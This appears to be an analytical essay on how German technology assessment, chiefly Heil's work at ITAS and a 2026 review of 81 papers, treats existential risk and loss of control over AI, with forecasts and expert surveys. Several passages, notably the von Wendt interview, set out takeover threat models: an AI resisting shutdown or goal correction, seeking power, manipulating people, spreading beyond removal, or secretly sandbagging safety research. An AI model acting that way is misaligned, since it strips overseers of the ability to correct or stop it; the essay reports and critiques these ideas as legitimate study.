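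The speed of the trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

This evidence shows that general-purpose systems can now do long stretches of skilled work, including some of the work of improving AI, though it does not show that machines will take over. Researchers can therefore investigate the early steps of Good's argument with data, so "academic in the bad sense" is no longer a fair description of the question.

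### Who estimates the likelihood, and when?

Heil's rule requires an estimate of likelihood, but the article gives neither a threshold nor a method for making the estimate. Estimates for AI have been changing within months. In mid-January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

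Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised their views even more sharply. They try to predict when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The one who expected this soonest had given it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. In November 2026 all of them thought it likely to happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Naam reviewed the same field that month and judged such forecasts wildly exaggerated.

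Technology assessment works much more slowly than this, and TAB needed about three years for its nanotechnology study. An assessor who excluded a technology at the start of such a project because it seemed unlikely could be relying on an outdated estimate long before the report came out. Likelihood also leaves out the size of the harm, an objection that defenders of speculative ethics raised against Nordmann. The rule would be more workable if assessors published their estimate with its date and reasons, and said in advance which developments would make them reopen the question.

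The rule works better for uploading. Nobody has a tested procedure for transferring a human mind, and the theory of identity behind the idea is still contestable. Heil's term "postbiology" groups uploading with machine superintelligence because both would leave human biology behind. But they depend on different research, and progress in one is little evidence of progress in the other, so a single judgment about how visionary postbiology is cannot be right for both.

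### The 2024 interview with Karl von Wendt

Five years after the article, Heil interviewed Karl von Wendt at length about loss of control over AI. The interview, *Artificial intelligence out of control* (2024), appeared in *TATuP*, a German journal for technology assessment. Von Wendt wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes science fiction as Karl Olsberg. His novel *Virtua*, about an AI that manipulates people and escapes control, had just come out. He rejects the label "activist" and says he wants to inform people.

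Von Wendt complains that hardly anyone in Germany takes the risks of AI seriously. Heil disputes this, pointing to studies and statements by technology assessors, the German Ethics Council and non-governmental organisations. He concedes that uncontrollable AI gets less attention. He also calls loss of control "still very speculative" and cites the columnist Sascha Lobo's warning that talk of future risks suits AI companies because it distracts from present ones. Von Wendt also distrusts Elon Musk and OpenAI's head Sam Altman, but notes that leading scientists without such obvious commercial motives signed a public warning in 2023. He would prefer to discuss the arguments rather than people's motives.

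That request conflicts with the part of vision assessment that examines who spreads a vision and why. Lobo may be right that the warnings are convenient for AI companies, but the risk may still be real.

Von Wendt calls an AI uncontrollable if it makes decisions automatically and can counter or evade every human attempt to correct or stop them. Such an AI might outwit people, or spread through technical infrastructure like a virus until nobody could remove it. Heil asks whether thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that resists control so that it can keep making paperclips, have any basis in current technology or are science fiction.

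Von Wendt answers that the case rests on theory, not on the state of the technology. Principal-agent theory in economics deals with the difficulty of getting someone else to do what one wants. A person who hires a builder may not explain the job clearly, the builder may want to do as little as possible for the money, and defects may appear only years later. Von Wendt expects all these problems to be worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court.

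Heil then asks whether the AI would need to develop goals of its own and recognise that control helps it achieve them. Von Wendt thinks any goal is enough if the AI can plan using a complex model of the world that includes itself. An AI cannot reach its goal if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing the goal, and to acquire power. Von Wendt calls these instrumental goals, because they are means to almost any end. He thinks conflict with human wishes is almost inevitable, since people want to be able to correct the system and turn it off.

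The argument is strong for a machine that pursues one fixed goal regardless of the consequences. It is weaker if developers can train a system to accept correction, or to stop when a limited task is done, because such a system would not treat shutdown as an obstacle. Von Wendt doubts that anyone can specify goals so reliably. Principal-agent theory cannot settle whether training can achieve this, which is an empirical question. Von Wendt said that the systems of early 2024, such as GPT-4, did not yet make and systematically pursue long-term plans. That is less reassuring now that later models can work through tasks that take people a day or more. Still, finishing a long task is not the same as pursuing a goal against the wishes of the person who set it.

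Von Wendt's urgency, unlike his theory, depends heavily on technical forecasts. Heil remarks that technology assessment avoids concrete statements about the more distant future, but still asks him for a date. Von Wendt fears that the critical phase could begin before 2030. He cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who in 2022 expected human-level AI in 20 to 50 years, and in 2023 shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years.

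Heil's most productive question is whether specialised systems could also cause a loss of control. Von Wendt largely agrees that general intelligence is the wrong measure. He says an AI that could plan and was superhumanly good at manipulating people might be dangerous even if it could not fry an egg. He also mentions a military system that gets out of control and starts a world war.

This is a problem for von Wendt's own proposal. He wants developers to stop advancing general AI until they understand it and can control it safely, and to put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He believes such systems could solve almost all scientific and social problems without endangering humanity. AlphaFold is a convincing example, but the military system is specialised too. A system's safety depends on whether it plans, what it can act on and whether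 people can interrupt it, so a moratorium defined by generality would miss some dangerous systems, a point Heil does not pursue.

He asks instead whether the European Union's AI Act might be enough. The version agreed in December 2023 required makers of general systems with large systemic risks to evaluate their models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Von Wendt is sceptical, because nobody understands why models like GPT-4 decide as they do. He wants research into the conditions under which AI becomes uncontrollable, so that governments can draw clearer red lines.

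### What changed between the two texts

As an interviewer, Heil may raise an objection just to hear the answer, so his questions don't always show what he believes. He gives his own view when he defends German risk research and when he agrees with von Wendt that companies in a race neglect safety. He says that "Greed eats brain" is probably the only true anthropological constant. His own view that loss of control is very speculative had changed little since 2019.

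In 2019 Heil dismissed AI takeover in two sentences and tied it to consciousness. In 2024 he instead asked how loss of control would come about, which systems could cause it and whether the law is adequate, without referring to consciousness. He also treated specialised AI, which he had not wanted the takeover debate to overshadow, as a possible cause of the catastrophe.

In his introduction to the interview, Heil justifies the attention to uncontrollable AI by pointing out that politicians and the media have increasingly argued about it since the success of ChatGPT. He does not say that he now considers the danger more likely. The public debate is reason enough for vision assessment to study the idea's influence, but the interview goes further. Heil and von Wendt discuss whether the danger is real and what governments should do about it, which is the kind of debate that the 2019 rule reserved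 for technologies with some likelihood of being realised. Either Heil had come to think that uncontrollable AI met that condition, or he had stopped applying the rule strictly.

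## The 2026 review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI

Heil's interview with von Wendt was part of a project on uncontrollable AI that Heil led at ITAS in 2024 and 2025, with funding from Germany's research ministry. According to the project's web page, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the team planned to begin with a literature review and then run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading those of others. The team would then interview experts to relate the findings to Germany.

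The team also wanted outside specialists to examine the technology. In a call for proposals, ITAS's *Existential risk of AI*, it offered up to 70,000 euros for a report due in September 2025. The specialists were to identify the conditions necessary for AI to escape control and assess how far current systems already meet them. They were also to examine whether instrumental convergence, the idea behind von Wendt's expectation that an AI would resist shutdown, is an assumption or a necessary consequence of how advanced AI works, and what evidence supports it.

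The project's publication list includes the interview, several talks and the finished literature review, but no results from the Delphi survey, the expert interviews or the commissioned report. The review, *AI going rogue?*, is by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). The first two authors contributed equally and Heil is listed third, so its judgments may not all be Heil's own.

### How the authors chose the papers

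The review examines what writers on AI and existential risk take for granted. Much of this debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, but the authors chose peer-reviewed work because they assumed that academic standards would ensure careful argument. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. Screening the abstracts reduced these to 110, and closer reading to 81. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81 papers, using a common coding sheet. The *Full list of literature corpus* (2025) is public, so others can check the selection.

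This design misses much technical work. Studies of AI models' behavior often appear as preprints or company reports, which these databases mostly leave out, and someone who studies how a model deceives its trainers may never use the phrase "existential risk". The review acknowledges that the databases omit some publications and apparently some scientific views, referring to those of critics of the existential risk debate. The same gap also affects research that might support the warnings.

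The review also gives no counts for its findings, only phrases such as "many" papers or "a considerable proportion", so readers cannot tell whether a habit appears in fifteen papers or sixty.

### Consciousness, probabilities and missing politics

Many of the papers define AI by comparison with people, citing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, or contests in chess and Go. (The review credits the Go victory to Aleph Alpha, a German company, but the winner was DeepMind's AlphaGo.) Bareis and colleagues object that success in a bounded task is poor evidence of general ability, and that the comparison presents machines as rivals from the start.

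Many of the papers link loss of control to inner states such as consciousness or sentience. According to one, a new era begins when AI becomes self-conscious, and according to another, AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. The reviewers criticize such papers for treating machine consciousness as a matter of time without explaining how more computing power would produce it. The criticism is fair, since philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether it could. A few papers avoid the problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky, for example, start from rights that need protection, such as the rights to life and property, and consider threats to them from any system, however intelligent.

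Like Heil's 2019 verdict, the complaint does not apply to worries that are only about how an AI behaves. A model that secretly did poor work on safety research, for example, would be a problem whether or not it was conscious.

Calculations of when advanced AI will arrive appear throughout the literature. Several papers cite a survey in which experts gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2061, and one author puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses look precise and imply that somebody must act. They also see an attempt to create urgency in other papers' descriptions of a sudden leap from weaker-than-human AI to superintelligence.

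One of their examples looks different in the original. They report an estimate that "language agents" could reduce the likelihood of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. Language agents are programs that use a language model to plan, and that store their goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, begin with an older estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Assuming that somebody builds AGI, it multiplies four conditional probabilities:

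- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones
- 0.65 that some systems then seek power
- 0.4 that they disempower humanity permanently
- 0.95 that this amounts to an existential catastrophe

The product is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". If these words mean division by ten and by two, the result is 0.05 per cent. If they mean cuts of 50 and 25 per cent, it is 1.9 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give both figures as illustrations and admit that they find it hard to assign precise probabilities. Bareis and colleagues report only the smaller figure, which makes the paper look more exact than it is. Still, two readings of the same words give results that differ by a factor of almost forty, which supports their general distrust of such calculations.

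The review's third question concerns the conditions that any AI future depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment, ownership and geopolitics. According to the authors, almost no paper in the corpus does them justice, and most present AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. They name three exceptions:

- David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that the singularity hypothesis ignores physical limits on chips and the rising effort needed for each new discovery. AI has since improved quickly despite those limits, but Thorstad's target is growth that continues until machines exceed humans as far as humans exceed mice, and no data reach that far.
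- Leggett compares out-of-control AI to corporate capitalism, a "machine" that already manipulates people better than any person could and has the single goal of a return on capital.
- Singler studies "AI apocalypticism" and how stories about AI, from experts and lay people alike, affect the way people see the future and themselves.

The databases partly explain the gap. Writers on AI safety had discussed competition and institutions well before September 2024, but mostly in essays and preprints. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step, mentions several of these. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at pursuing whatever it can measure. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described how competition could gradually transfer control to AI, with automated companies preferring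 to trade with one another.

### The checklist, tried on one argument

Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. Its main questions are:

- Does the author justify AI's progress with games and benchmarks, or equate human abilities with those of machines?
- Does the argument rely on speculative criteria such as consciousness, or move from AI to AGI without saying what would count as AGI?
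- Does the author present the risk as something one can calculate, and use images of rupture or acceleration?
- Does the argument take account of economics, infrastructure, ownership and regulation?
- Do the author or the author's organisation have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI?

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, is a good test case from the corpus, because the paper sets out its reasoning in five premises:

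1. By 2100 humanity will be able to build AI that could permanently disempower it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI, it will.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. It will succeed by 2100.

The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed when it tried. Dung invites readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. A reader who gives each of the first four 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at about 41 per cent, while one who gives each 50 per cent arrives at about 6 per cent.

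Dung's paper has fewer problems with definitions than one might expect. It defines AGI as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, and argues that superiority in a few fields such as hacking, military strategy and persuasion could be enough. Dung does infer from improving benchmark results that larger models may reach AGI, and compares AI's possible power over people with people's power over chimpanzees. None of the paper's five premises requires a conscious machine, although Bareis and colleagues list it among those that invoke mental states such as consciousness, sentience or autonomy.

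Dung's tone is more open to criticism. The paper opens with a "specter" that haunts the world and concludes that, if its argument is sound, misaligned AI is among the most likely causes of death for children born today. It also relies on a forecast that the computing power available for training will grow roughly ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2100. The argument does not, however, require a sudden intelligence explosion.

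The question about economics and infrastructure is the most useful. Dung discusses commercial incentives, military competition and why a ban on AGI would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, which is more than the review's summary of the corpus suggests. But Dung also assumes that computing power will become so cheap that many states, companies and eventually small groups of citizens can build AGI. This assumption provides much of the support for the third premise, because every one of these actors would have to get alignment right at the first attempt. If chips and data centres cost so much that only a few firms can build AGI, far fewer actors have to succeed, and governments can monitor them more easily.

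The question about interests yields little, since Dung is an academic philosopher with no obvious financial stake in the conclusion.

The checklist has no question about the crux, whether developers can make a powerful AI do what they want. Dung argues that nobody can list everything people care about, and that a model may behave well in training but not in unfamiliar situations. Dung admits that lessons from weaker systems might carry over to stronger ones, in which case developers could learn by trial and error. Only experiments on AI systems can settle how far those lessons carry over. ITAS's call for a technical report came closer to this issue than the checklist does.

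### The open letters and their political effects

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories of the two texts included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament.

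Bareis and colleagues take this as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI already affects policy. Their main American example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests for the largest models and made companies liable for certain harms. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The review wrongly dates the rejection to August. Supporters of the warnings got the bill through the legislature but not into law, and no leading developer observed the six-month pause.

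The review also misrepresents where some of the people involved stand. It says ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, and it counts Andreessen among proponents who come from the longtermist movement. Andreessen wants faster AI development. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, and his firm campaigned against SB 1047. Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Technology investors may have a common interest in making AI seem powerful, but Andreessen and the people who wrote the open letters are opponents on regulation.

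### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Like Nordmann, the review argues that attention is scarce and that talk of extinction diverts it from issues such as the power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. Dramatic language makes this worse because the media reward it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this distraction argument and test its premises. According to critics, talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, gives technology executives too much say in policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it has any of these effects. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Newsom signed several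 bills on current problems such as deepfakes while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk, partly because he thought it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it have held steady or grown.

This is enough to reject the claim that attention to one risk *inevitably* displaces another. It is weaker evidence that no displacement occurs, because interest in present harms could have grown even more without the extinction debate. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Their co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the checklist's question about interests applies to them too.

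Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the division between present and existential dangers. In the usual "decisive" scenario, a superintelligence abruptly causes a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" scenario, in which misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions and economic disruption weaken society over a long period, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Nobody has established where the critical threshold for such a collapse would lie. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, regulating present harms also reduces existential risk, and the two concerns compete much less than the distraction argument implies.

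### Longtermism and the value of prevention

Bareis and colleagues see longtermism as the ethical background to part of the literature, and define it as the view that the lives of all possible future people are more valuable than those of people now living. If this refers to total value, it fits the strongest versions of longtermism, since there may be so many future people that their combined interests outweigh those of the present. But longtermists do not generally hold that each future person counts for more. William MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism, defines it more modestly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. His definition does not imply an obligation to maximise the total value in the universe, which Bareis and colleagues treat as part of longtermism.

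People can also care about preventing extinction without being longtermists. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify the effort. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that since American policymakers value a life at around 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's economic output per head.

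The result depends heavily on the probability. If the catastrophe killed everyone, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's two estimates would justify spending $5,000 or $190,000 per person. The review's criticism of such estimates is therefore a better objection to this case for prevention than its criticism of longtermism.

### From weak arguments to "wishful worries"

The review concludes that the futures described in the papers are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. The historian David Brock uses this phrase for problems that would be nice to have, compared with the real agonies of the present.

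The method cannot support such a strong conclusion. Bareis and colleagues examined the arguments in 81 papers, and poor arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small. They showed that many authors take too much for granted, which is a reason to discount those papers. To judge the risk itself, they would also have had to examine the best arguments outside the corpus and the behaviour of actual AI systems.

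The review argues that forecasts should consider neglected material conditions, including trade conflicts over chips, financial bubbles and the concentration of infrastructure. Not all of these conditions make catastrophe less likely. A chip shortage or a market crash would probably slow AI down, but rivalry between states could just as easily lead developers to skip safety tests.

### What surveys of experts measure

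Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations took no additional measures. They put dangerous AI capabilities highest, at 21.5 per cent, and competition between developers or states at 16.6 per cent. Even with practical countermeasures, they put five risks above 10 per cent.

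A "catastrophe" in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in damage, or comparable harm to something intangible such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina, for example, passed the financial threshold in 2005. The figures are therefore not estimates of the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief.

A survey by University College London seems to point the other way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that the team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Of the 3,718 coded answers, 3.4 per cent concerned existential risk and another 4.0 per cent alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Karanam concludes that researchers worry mainly about how people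 use AI today.

The question was about people's greatest worry, however, not the probability of a disaster. A researcher could believe that AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and still name fraud, because fraud is already happening. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey on probabilities, in which between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10 per cent. Many researchers apparently consider the danger substantial without ranking it first. If ITAS publishes results from its own Delphi survey, their meaning will depend on whether the survey covered concern or likelihood, and on how bad an outcome had to be to count.
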